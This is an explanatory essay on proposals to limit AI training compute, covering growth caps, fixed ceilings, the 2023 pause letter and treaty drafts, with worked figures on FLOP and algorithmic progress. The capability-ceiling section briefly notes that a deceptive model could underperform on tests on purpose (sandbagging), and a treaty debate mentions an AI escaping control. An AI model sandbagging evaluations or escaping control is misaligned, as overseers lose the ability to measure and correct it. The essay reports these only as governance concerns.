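# Limiting the growth of AI training compute or fixing a ceiling on it

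## Training compute, algorithmic progress and the shapes a limit can take

A limit on training compute caps how much computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed such limits to slow the development of the most advanced systems, known as frontier AI. The appeal is largely practical. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) point out that frontier AI requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can look for.

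The proposals differ in how the maximum changes after the first year. A fixed ceiling keeps it constant, a falling ceiling lowers it over time, and a growth cap raises it at a set annual rate. Some proposals lower the ceiling because training methods improve, so a developer today needs less computation than a few years ago to train an equally good model.

### Counting computation

Training an AI model means running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step, such as one multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which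 runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which would take one A100 at full speed about two thousand years.

Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. An increase from 10^25 to 10^26 is one OOM. A doubling is 0.3 OOM, and growth of 58% is 0.2 OOM, because 10^0.2 is about 1.58.

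Developers pay for more training compute because it has produced better models. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and researchers have found that loss falls along fairly smooth curves, called scaling laws, as training compute increases. Lower loss has mostly gone along with better performance on useful tasks. Epoch AI credits scale with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024. GPT-2 produced rudimentary text in 2019, and GPT-4, which solved difficult problems in 2023, used roughly ten thousand times as much training compute by Epoch AI's figures. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) notes that more compute also lets researchers run more experiments to test new algorithms.

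A limit on compute is an indirect and imprecise limit on what models can do. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Performance on some tasks has got worse with scale, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6, and recommended "4 to 5 times a year" as a summary of the recent trend. Its latest figure, in *Trends in AI* as updated on 5 November 2026, is 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

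Training compute has grown through more chips, better chips and longer runs, but there may be little room left to lengthen runs. Training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense. The trend reaches that length around 2027. Developers could compensate with even more chips. If they do not, compute growth will slow even without a limit, and a limit would prevent less growth than the historical trend suggests.

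### Adding algorithms to the count

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, were already combining it with hardware and spending into a single quantity, effective compute. The definition is

E = C × A

where C is physical training compute in FLOP and A is the gain from better algorithms since some base year, in which A = 1. If A has reached 3, a run of 10^26 FLOP gives the result that 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have given with the methods of the base year. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) build the same idea into *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of the economics of automation, where each physical FLOP is worth a growing number of "effective FLOP".

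Suppose that over one year C is multiplied by c and A by a. Then E is multiplied by c × a. Taking logarithms to base ten turns the product into a sum:

log E(next year) − log E(this year) = log c + log a

The base-ten logarithm of a yearly growth factor is growth in OOM a year, so growth in effective compute (E) is the sum of growth in physical compute (log c) and growth in algorithmic efficiency (log a). A fixed ceiling sets log c to zero, but E keeps growing at the rate of algorithmic progress. To hold E constant, log c has to equal minus log a, so regulators would have to divide the ceiling each year by the factor by which algorithms improved. Heim and Koessler make this point about regulatory thresholds, noting that lowering a threshold at the pace of algorithmic progress keeps it tied to a constant level of capability.

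Suppose a developer's largest run uses 10^26 FLOP, a level that Epoch AI estimates xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass, in February 2025. Suppose also that algorithms improve threefold a year under any rule, and that training compute grows fourfold a year without a limit. Both rates are round numbers near the historical record. For algorithms, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. After five years, the gain from algorithms, A, is 3^5, or 243, in every case.

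| Rule | Largest run after five years | Change in C | Change in E |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 × 10^29 FLOP | × 1,024 | × 250,000 |
| Growth cap of 58% a year | 1 × 10^27 FLOP | × 10 | × 2,400 |
| Fixed ceiling | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | none | × 243 |
| Ceiling cut to a third each year | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | ÷ 243 | none |

The 10^29 in the top row is not fanciful, since Epoch AI judged runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP technically feasible by 2030.

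The fixed ceiling mostly delays growth in effective compute. The unlimited developer multiplies E by 12 each year and so passes the 243-fold mark after about 2.2 years, while the developer under the ceiling needs five. Under the growth cap, a developer needs five years to get what the unlimited developer gets in about 3.1. Effective compute still grows under the fixed ceiling, at a bit less than half its unlimited speed. After five years, the growth cap and the fixed ceiling are only a factor of ten apart, because algorithms contribute a factor of 243 under both and the cap lets training compute grow by just 0.2 OOM a year.

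The falling ceiling looks drastic by comparison. The last run it permits uses only slightly more compute than GPT-3's, although better algorithms should let that run match one of 10^26 FLOP at the start.

The results change considerably with the assumed rates. If compute without a limit grows fivefold a year, as in Epoch AI's latest figure, the rise in the top row becomes 760,000-fold. If algorithmic efficiency only doubles each year, E grows 32-fold under the fixed ceiling, and regulators need only halve the ceiling each year to keep E constant.

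### Does a limit on compute slow the algorithms too?

The weakest assumption in the example is that algorithms improve equally fast under every rule. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt it. The researchers trained small models of two designs, the LSTM and the transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The gain from switching designs therefore grew with the scale of training. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that such scale-dependent gains make up most of the algorithmic progress they could account for up to 2023. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

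If that is right, 243 is too high for the fixed ceiling. A falling ceiling would do more than hold effective compute level, because smaller runs would also lose part of the algorithmic gain. A major caveat is that the transformers in these experiments had at most about 29 million parameters, and the big numbers come from extrapolating the curves far beyond that size.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It lists 36 innovations behind two openly documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the experiments for each. Even a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, or eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of them. The estimates leave out failed and unpublished experiments and much of the later testing at scale, so the innovations took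 more compute to discover than the estimates suggest. However, researchers short of compute would presumably use it more carefully.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Barnett puts the original transformer experiments at 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. The idea took little compute to find, but its benefits kept growing with scale. A ceiling on training runs would probably still allow many such discoveries but make some of them less useful, though I don't think the evidence supports putting a number on this.

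Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, and none when compared with an ordinary transformer. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. Regulators can still count physical FLOP, but they have to guess how fast to adjust a limit based on it.

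### What the limit applies to

All the rules in the example apply to a single training run, which is a small part of what a large developer does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the usual unit for comparing AI chips. One H100 can perform roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. At full speed, the whole fleet could perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP a year, enough for some 500 runs of 10^26 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP on a training run would therefore leave most of the machines free for other work.

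Much of that work is research. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and the other half to serve users. Epoch AI estimated that most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. A limit on research compute would cover those experiments. Barnett describes two ways to set one. The first is a budget of operations, for example 10^21 FLOP a month for each developer. The second is a cap on the hardware a developer may own and use, for example five H100s. The budget limits total computation, while the hardware cap limits its speed, so a patient developer can partly get around the cap by running the same chips for longer.

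A limit on the compute stock, the total capacity of the AI chips in existence, would apply to the making and selling of chips. The capacity sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A limit on the stock would affect many users besides the frontier developers, who by Epoch AI's account probably do not use most of the world's AI compute. A limit on training runs alone would let chips keep accumulating. This is one source of what critics call an overhang, a jump in capability that developers could make quickly once the limit ended.

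Rules about training also don't cover the compute used to run a finished model, which developers can increase by letting the model reason for longer or by having it produce many answers and picking the best. Erdil and colleagues assume that one to two OOM of this extra compute can replace about one OOM of training compute, up to a limit of a few OOM. A rule must also define "training". Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to its compute. But a limit that counted only pre-training would miss the reinforcement learning that follows it, and Barnett noted a year later that developers were spending more and more compute on that stage.

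A capability ceiling avoids these questions by limiting what a model can do, as measured by tests, however much compute went into it. This is closer to what most advocates of limits care about. But testers can't examine a model until it at least partly exists, whereas a developer can calculate training compute before starting. Small changes in a test's wording can also shift the result, and a developer could make a model underperform on purpose, or a deceptive model could do so itself, which researchers call sandbagging.

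Many of the compute figures in existing law are reporting thresholds rather than limits, because a developer who crosses one takes on duties but may continue. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that about 30 publicly available models had passed that figure by April 2025. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes both a threshold and a limit. It requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and forbids runs above 10^24.

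## A growth cap: the 2023 target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year

In 2023 OpenAI twice suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI grows, first in compute and then in capability. In February its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the leading developers might "at some point" need to agree on a cap for "the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". The document is OpenAI's plan for artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Altman didn't propose a rate or say how developers would know when the cap was needed. He argued for going slowly because a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt, and because a slower takeoff, when AI speeds up its own progress, is easier to make safe.

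The blogger Scott Alexander objected to the timing. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared OpenAI to an oil firm that carries on as usual while planning to get everything right at an indefinite later date.

On 22 May, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever returned to the subject in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and they wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project for existing efforts to join, or the developers could agree to limit growth in frontier capability to "a certain rate per year", backed by a new international organisation. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect any effort above a threshold of capability or compute. They argued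 against stopping development entirely. Superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year and more groups are trying to build it, so they thought a stop would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

A limit on capability growth is broader than the limit on compute growth that Altman had suggested in February, because it would cover gains from better algorithms as well as from bigger training runs. It is also harder to apply, because OpenAI named no unit of capability. OpenAI still gave no rate for the limit.

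### A target with a number

Nardo (2023) had meanwhile made a more exact proposal on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, posted on 30 March, proposed that humanity keep growth in the compute used for machine-learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2020 until 2050. Nardo credited the figure to Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, and added that training compute had grown at about this rate before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the deep learning boom. By 2023 the rate was about 0.5 OOM a year.

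Nardo modeled the target on the 2°C goal in the Paris climate agreement. Governments and campaigners who disagree about carbon taxes can all still refer to 2°C, and each knows that the others do. Nardo wanted a number that would work the same way for AI, and so deliberately attached no policy to it. Nardo also gave no official justification, so that people with different reasons could support the same figure.

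The limit for each year follows from one line:

log10(limit in FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The 24 stands for 10^24 FLOP, Nardo's reading of the largest runs of 2022 from Epoch AI's chart. Each year adds 0.2 to the logarithm, so the limit doubles every 18 months and rises a hundredfold each decade. It was 10^24 FLOP in 2022, is 6.3 × 10^24 in 2026, and reaches 10^25 in 2027, 10^26 in 2032 and 4 × 10^29 in 2050. Under the target, ten years of growth at the 2023 rate would take 25 years, and ten years of growth at the 0.7 OOM a year that Epoch AI now measures would take 35.

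Nardo fixed the start of the limit at 1 January 2022, however late the agreement came, so anyone who wanted a looser limit had less reason to drag out the talks. Had the limit started on the day of signing, from the largest model then in existence, each year of delay would have raised every later limit by 0.3 OOM, or a factor of two, because training compute was growing by 0.5 OOM a year and the limit would grow by only 0.2. At today's growth rate, a year's delay would raise later limits by a factor of about three.

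An early start also put the limit below models that already existed. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the post, and Nardo used an estimate of 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its training. The base-10 logarithm of that number is 25.45, which is 1.45 above the starting value. At 0.2 a year, the limit would take 7.24 years to rise that far, reaching GPT-4's level in late March 2029, six years after the model's actual release.

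The exact date depends on the estimate and on how one reads the rule. With Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the wait ends in July 2028. If the limit rises only once a year, as in Nardo's list of yearly maximums, the 2029 limit of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP is slightly too low for the higher estimate, and the wait lasts until January 2030.

Nardo counted the delay as a benefit. It would amount to a moratorium on models larger than GPT-4 until 2029, while the economy continued to absorb existing ones. Nardo called this an "AI Summer Harvest" and argued that society needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock the size of ChatGPT, so faster growth would bring little extra benefit. The post gives no data to support the five-to-ten-year estimate.

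### The 2026 limit and the models of 2026

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly 80 times the 2026 limit, and the target would not allow a run that large until the middle of 2035. Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP, came almost seven years before the target would have allowed any model to pass that level.

The newest models are probably even larger. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 160 times the limit. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates that it takes 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to pre-train the largest models of 2026, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is probably one of them. A training run of that size would be about 200 times the limit, and the target would not permit it until 2037.

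A commenter under *My picture of the present in AI* shows how to estimate such a number from the hardware. Some 200,000 H100 chips, working at the low numerical precision now common in training, can perform about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Three months at 40% of that speed gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The number of chips and the length of the run are informed guesses, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but the run would still be about a hundred times too big.

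The largest data center of late 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be able to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Under the target, the first run of that size would still be more than two years away.

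### The effective training footprint

The comparisons so far count only physical operations. Nardo did not precisely define what the target measures, but suggested a quantity called the effective training footprint. It starts from the FLOP used to train a model since its parameters were random. Developers who fine-tune an existing model must include the compute used to train the original, and those who combine several models into one system must add up their footprints. These rules stop developers from splitting a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the limit.

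The last rule adjusts for algorithmic improvements. If a major innovation divides the FLOP needed for a given test score by some factor, the rule multiplies the footprint of every model that uses it by the same factor. The footprint therefore measures effective compute, which makes the growth cap much stricter than a cap on raw compute.

The limit on the footprint rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they alone add 0.48 OOM a year to the footprint. The limit on physical compute then has to fall by the difference, about 0.28 OOM a year, so each year's limit is 53% of the one before. It halves in 0.30 ÷ 0.28 years, or about 13 months.

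| Year | Limit on the footprint (FLOP) | Gain from algorithms since 2022 | Limit on physical compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 81 | 7.8 × 10^22 |
| 2027 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 243 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 2032 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 59,000 | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| 2050 | 4.0 × 10^29 | 2.3 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^16 |

On these assumptions, the physical limit for 2026 is about a quarter of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. It is also about one-thirteenth of the 10^24 FLOP above which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training, although the growth cap sounds milder. By 2050 a single A100 chip could perform the largest legal run in under a minute. Algorithms are very unlikely to improve threefold a year for 28 years, so the last row is not a forecast. But physical compute can grow under this rule only if algorithms improve by less than 58% a year, and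 most estimates of algorithmic progress are far higher.

The cap's effect depends more on what regulators measure than on the choice of 0.2. If they counted only physical FLOP while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, developers could match GPT-4 with ever smaller runs, and a model of that quality would have become legal in early 2024. The wait would last until 2029 only if the footprint included algorithmic gains. Over ten years, a cap on physical FLOP alone would let effective compute grow by a factor of nearly six million, compared with a factor of 100 if the cap included algorithmic gains.

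Regulators who chose the footprint would have to know how fast algorithms improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three roughly matching estimates, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Regulators would then have to halve the physical limit every nine to 14 months. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) proposes that the compute later developers need to reproduce an existing capability falls much faster, by a factor of 60 a year. Regulators who accepted that figure would have to halve the limit about every ten weeks. One reader replied that 60 was an overestimate but that 3 was too low.

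Part of this disagreement is about what to count. A developer catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs, and the footprint's definition leaves open whether that is an algorithmic innovation. The definition also covers only "major" innovations, so someone would have to decide which ones are major, and many small improvements could go uncounted.

If the falling limit also slowed algorithmic progress, it would not have to fall as fast. Barnett's results suggest that regulators could not count on much of a slowdown, but they also show that the compute used to develop the more resource-intensive innovations doubles each year. A limit that nearly halves each year would put more and more of these innovations out of reach.

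### Objections and replies

Readers raised most of the difficulties within days, in the comments on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. One thought the limit had to start from the largest existing model. If it started lower, every developer without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029, and few would sign. Nardo replied that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The reader answered that those powers could threaten others with embargo or invasion, while GPT-4 gave OpenAI no means of enforcing a monopoly, and that most of the countries outside the treaty had built nuclear weapons anyway. Nardo then distinguished a target from a policy, and said the 2°C climate target had helped people coordinate without any such enforcement.

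That answer is fair up to a point, but a target is useful only if developers can imagine meeting it. In 2023 one leading model was far above the target. Now any developer at the frontier would have to cut its largest runs by a factor of about 100 and then wait a decade to return to their present size. A later starting point would solve this problem but allow larger runs sooner. If the same 0.2 OOM a year started from 10^27 FLOP in 2026, the limit would reach 10^28 in 2031, a level that Nardo's version allows only in 2042. It would also reward developers for having raced ahead, which the fixed base year was meant to prevent.

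Another reader asked why the limit should rise at a fixed rate, since climate targets do not prescribe a fixed amount of warming per decade. This reader preferred a moratorium until researchers had made measurable progress in understanding AI systems. The reply was that the target would work as a moratorium until 2029, because GPT-4's training compute had already exceeded it.

This does not really answer the question. The limit would start to allow larger models in 2029 whether or not anyone had learned to control them, and it would keep rising at the same speed after a serious accident. Nardo's refusal to give an official justification makes the problem worse, because without an agreed purpose nobody can judge whether 0.2 is too fast. The best defence of a fixed rate is probably that negotiators can write down a schedule of compute limits today, whereas they would have to argue about every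 claim of progress in safety if the limit depended on it.

A third commenter worried that an overhang would build up if the limit grew more slowly than computing in general. The commenter suggested a rate slightly above Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Another reader pointed out that a doubling every 18 months was already slightly faster than that. The commenter conceded the point but added that Moore's law might stop being a guide once AI systems helped to design chips.

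The comparison has held up well on price but not on quantity. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 0.17 OOM a year since 2023, so the chips for the largest permitted run would cost only about 6% more each year. But total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That is twice the growth factor of the limit, so the ratio of the world's computing capacity to the largest legal run would double every year. The reply also depends on regulators counting physical FLOP. If they count the footprint, the physical limit falls as chips improve, and the ratio grows even faster.

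The most constructive suggestion came from a reader who proposed limiting test results instead of compute. The average score on a basket of benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, could rise only by a set percentage each year. This would cover gains from better algorithms and fine-tuning as well as from compute, and it is close to the capability limit that OpenAI proposed two months later. A reply compared the basket to the way economists measure inflation, and suggested keeping the limit on compute but using the basket to decide how far to adjust it each year. That would give regulators a way to estimate the algorithmic part of the footprint.

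The reader who proposed the basket soon noticed that developers could avoid the limit by moving into areas the tests did not cover, so regulators would have to keep adding new tests. Percentage scores can also understate progress near the top of the scale. A rise from 90% to 99% increases the score by only a tenth but removes nine out of ten errors. Companies that release models without publishing in a journal would also have a reason to score low under such a rule. The reader argued that researchers had no reason to cheat because journals would reject papers that exceeded the limit, but that hardly applies to these companies.

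Some of the measuring has become easier since 2023, because Epoch AI now combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI describes the growth of training compute since 2020 with one steady rate, so a cap on training compute would probably not have limited much of that acceleration, while a cap on the index would have.

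## A fixed ceiling: treaty drafts from 2023 to MIRI's agreement

Nardo's growth cap would have let models larger than GPT-4 return in 2029. Other campaigners in the spring of 2023 wanted to stop larger training runs first and decide later when they could resume. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March. A week later Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total has since passed 31,000.

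The signatories quoted OpenAI's sentence from February about agreeing "at some point" to limit the growth of compute, and added, "That point is now." They wanted a public, verifiable six-month pause by every major developer, not just slower growth, and a government moratorium if the developers could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. Work on making existing systems safer and more accurate could continue.

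The letter was vague as a limit on compute. "More powerful than GPT-4" describes capability, and the letter gave no FLOP figure or test. The six-month pause was also short, because training compute was growing about fourfold a year and the pause would have held back only about one doubling.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay for TIME magazine, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. So he wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

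*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* proposes a cap on the computing power that anyone, including governments and militaries, may use to train an AI system. Governments would lower the cap over the years to make up for more efficient algorithms. Yudkowsky named neither a starting figure nor a rate of reduction. He favored one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but would drop it at once if it complicated matters. States would track every AI chip sold and have to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

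This last demand drew most of the criticism of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader thought the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, was almost certain of catastrophe, but was insane for anyone who put the chance below 20%. Others pointed to Israel's airstrikes on nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, which did not lead to war. But neither country had nuclear weapons, so the examples are weak evidence about what a strike on China would lead to.

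### Miotti's treaty and the consortium

By November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had proposed legal text that set the ceiling, called the "Moratorium Threshold", at 10^24 FLOP, the same figure from which Nardo had started the growth cap. Andrea Miotti worked at the AI company Conjecture, whose chief executive had signed the pause letter.

Signatory states would ban developing, possessing or using systems above the threshold. Training GPT-4 had taken about 20 times that much compute, so states would have had to switch it off. A lower threshold, the "Danger Threshold", stood at 10^21 FLOP. Developers of systems between the two thresholds would have to follow rules on matters such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits. These rules would have covered even GPT-2, which took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train. States would also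 ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they took to build.

Miotti expected the thresholds to fall. The treaty describes them as imperfect proxies and recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, because of better algorithms and other improvements such as new ways of prompting a model. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium line. The treaty has no formula for lowering it, so they would have to negotiate each cut. An international agency would eventually take over adjusting both lines, but the signatories promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating it. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

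That clause touches on a dispute about who, if anyone, may work above the ceiling. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the month before, also proposed a global compute cap, starting with national caps in the United States and the United Kingdom. The international body set out in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would enforce the global cap but be exempt from it. Miotti's treaty does not mention such an exemption, although its agency would research highly powerful AI to learn how to control it.

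One reader of the treaty welcomed the omission and argued that an exempt consortium could not work. If the ceiling is so low that crossing it is clearly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure crossing it is safe, the consortium faces the same danger as anyone else, because an AI that escapes control is equally dangerous whoever built it. The reader also thought that people would accept a rule without exceptions because everyone might die otherwise, but would not accept that a more responsible group should build the dangerous AI for them.

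The argument is strong if nobody knows how to control such a system at all, but weaker if care reduces the risk, because then some training runs would be too risky for companies racing each other but acceptable for a slow, well-guarded project. The political half of the argument is more convincing, because a government that distrusts the consortium's leading members would see the exemption as a monopoly and would have a reason to stay out or cheat.

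### MIRI's limits on training

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has the same ceiling as Miotti's, 10^24 FLOP. It is looser in one respect, because with algorithms improving threefold a year, a run of that size would be worth about nine times as much effective compute after two years. But it is much tighter relative to the frontier, since 10^24 FLOP was a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute in 2023 and is about one five-hundredth of Grok 4's.

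An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. It sets the same limits on training as the November version but creates a central international agency under a council of 15 states. The November version instead puts the United States and China in charge, with a technical body to coordinate the work, and leaves much of the checking to the two countries' own intelligence services.

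The agreement sets three limits on training. The last column of the table shows how long a developer would need to reach each limit with 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored. The times are for chips running at half their peak speed in the 8-bit number format now common in training.

| Size of run | Rule for anything larger | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 7 days |
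| 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden as further training of a finished model | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | 2 years |

"Training" covers anything that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so developers could not avoid the limit by moving compute from pre-training to later stages. Low-precision operations count in full, which stops a developer from halving its total by switching to a smaller number format. Any unauthorised training beyond the limits legally counts as an attempt to build superintelligence.

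A developer planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP must first submit all training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The run may use only methods on a list maintained by the technical body, which can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The If Anyone Builds It draft was more lenient, letting a developer go ahead if the agency had not answered or asked for more time within 30 days.

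The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP deals mainly with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have openly available weights, the parameters needed to run a copy, so no government could realistically recall them. The agreement lets people keep using all models from before it took effect and train them a little further, but not modify them heavily. As worded, the limit applies to each run, so a developer might try to get around it by doing several runs in succession, although inspectors would have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP.

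Because old models would stay in use, the agreement would in practice freeze general-purpose AI at its level on the day the agreement took effect. A new model trained at the ceiling would be weaker than the ones already in service, so few companies would have a reason to train one. The frozen level therefore depends more on the start date than on the 10^24 ceiling. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence research much just by running. They warned that if such models existed, governments would have to police how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is far more intrusive. An agreement that started today would exempt the much larger models of 2026.

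Both versions allow exceptions case by case, whereas Yudkowsky called for "no exceptions" in 2023. Exceptions can be made for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, for example, and can include supervised training runs above 10^24 FLOP. In the earlier draft, an exception needs a two-thirds vote of the council, or ten of 15 votes. In the November version, the technical body grants exceptions for activities its Director-General considers safe, and either the United States or China can veto them.

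### Chips and research

A ceiling on training is hard to enforce if inspectors can't find the chips. Each country would have 120 days to locate every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, place it in a declared facility and hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Companies would still own the chips and could continue serving existing models, with inspectors on site.

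Splitting a cluster between buildings would not avoid the limit, because the definition covers chips that have a fast connection between them or work together on one task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit. The limit is twice what the book describes as clearly safe.

MIRI doubts that governments could reliably enforce the 16-chip limit. Inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 anyway because, as the table shows, a hidden cluster of that size would have to run continuously for two years to reach the ceiling, and someone might notice it in that time.

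One reader thought the 16-chip limit a bit too low and suggested about 64. By the reader's estimate, 16 chips at half speed would need almost 2,000 years to repeat the largest known training run, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and had not caused a catastrophe. With algorithms ten times better, 64 chips would still need about 50 years. A member of MIRI's team replied that the calculation should use the faster 8-bit format and that algorithms had improved more than tenfold over the past 50 years. The larger disagreement was over the acceptable level of compute: the reader treated the largest existing run as proof of a safe level, while MIRI wants unmonitored developers to stay well below 10^24 FLOP.

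Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute limit alone would not pause AI, because algorithms could still improve even if chips were perfectly controlled. Yudkowsky and Miotti would lower the ceiling to compensate. Scher and colleagues try to stop algorithms from improving by restricting research as well as compute.

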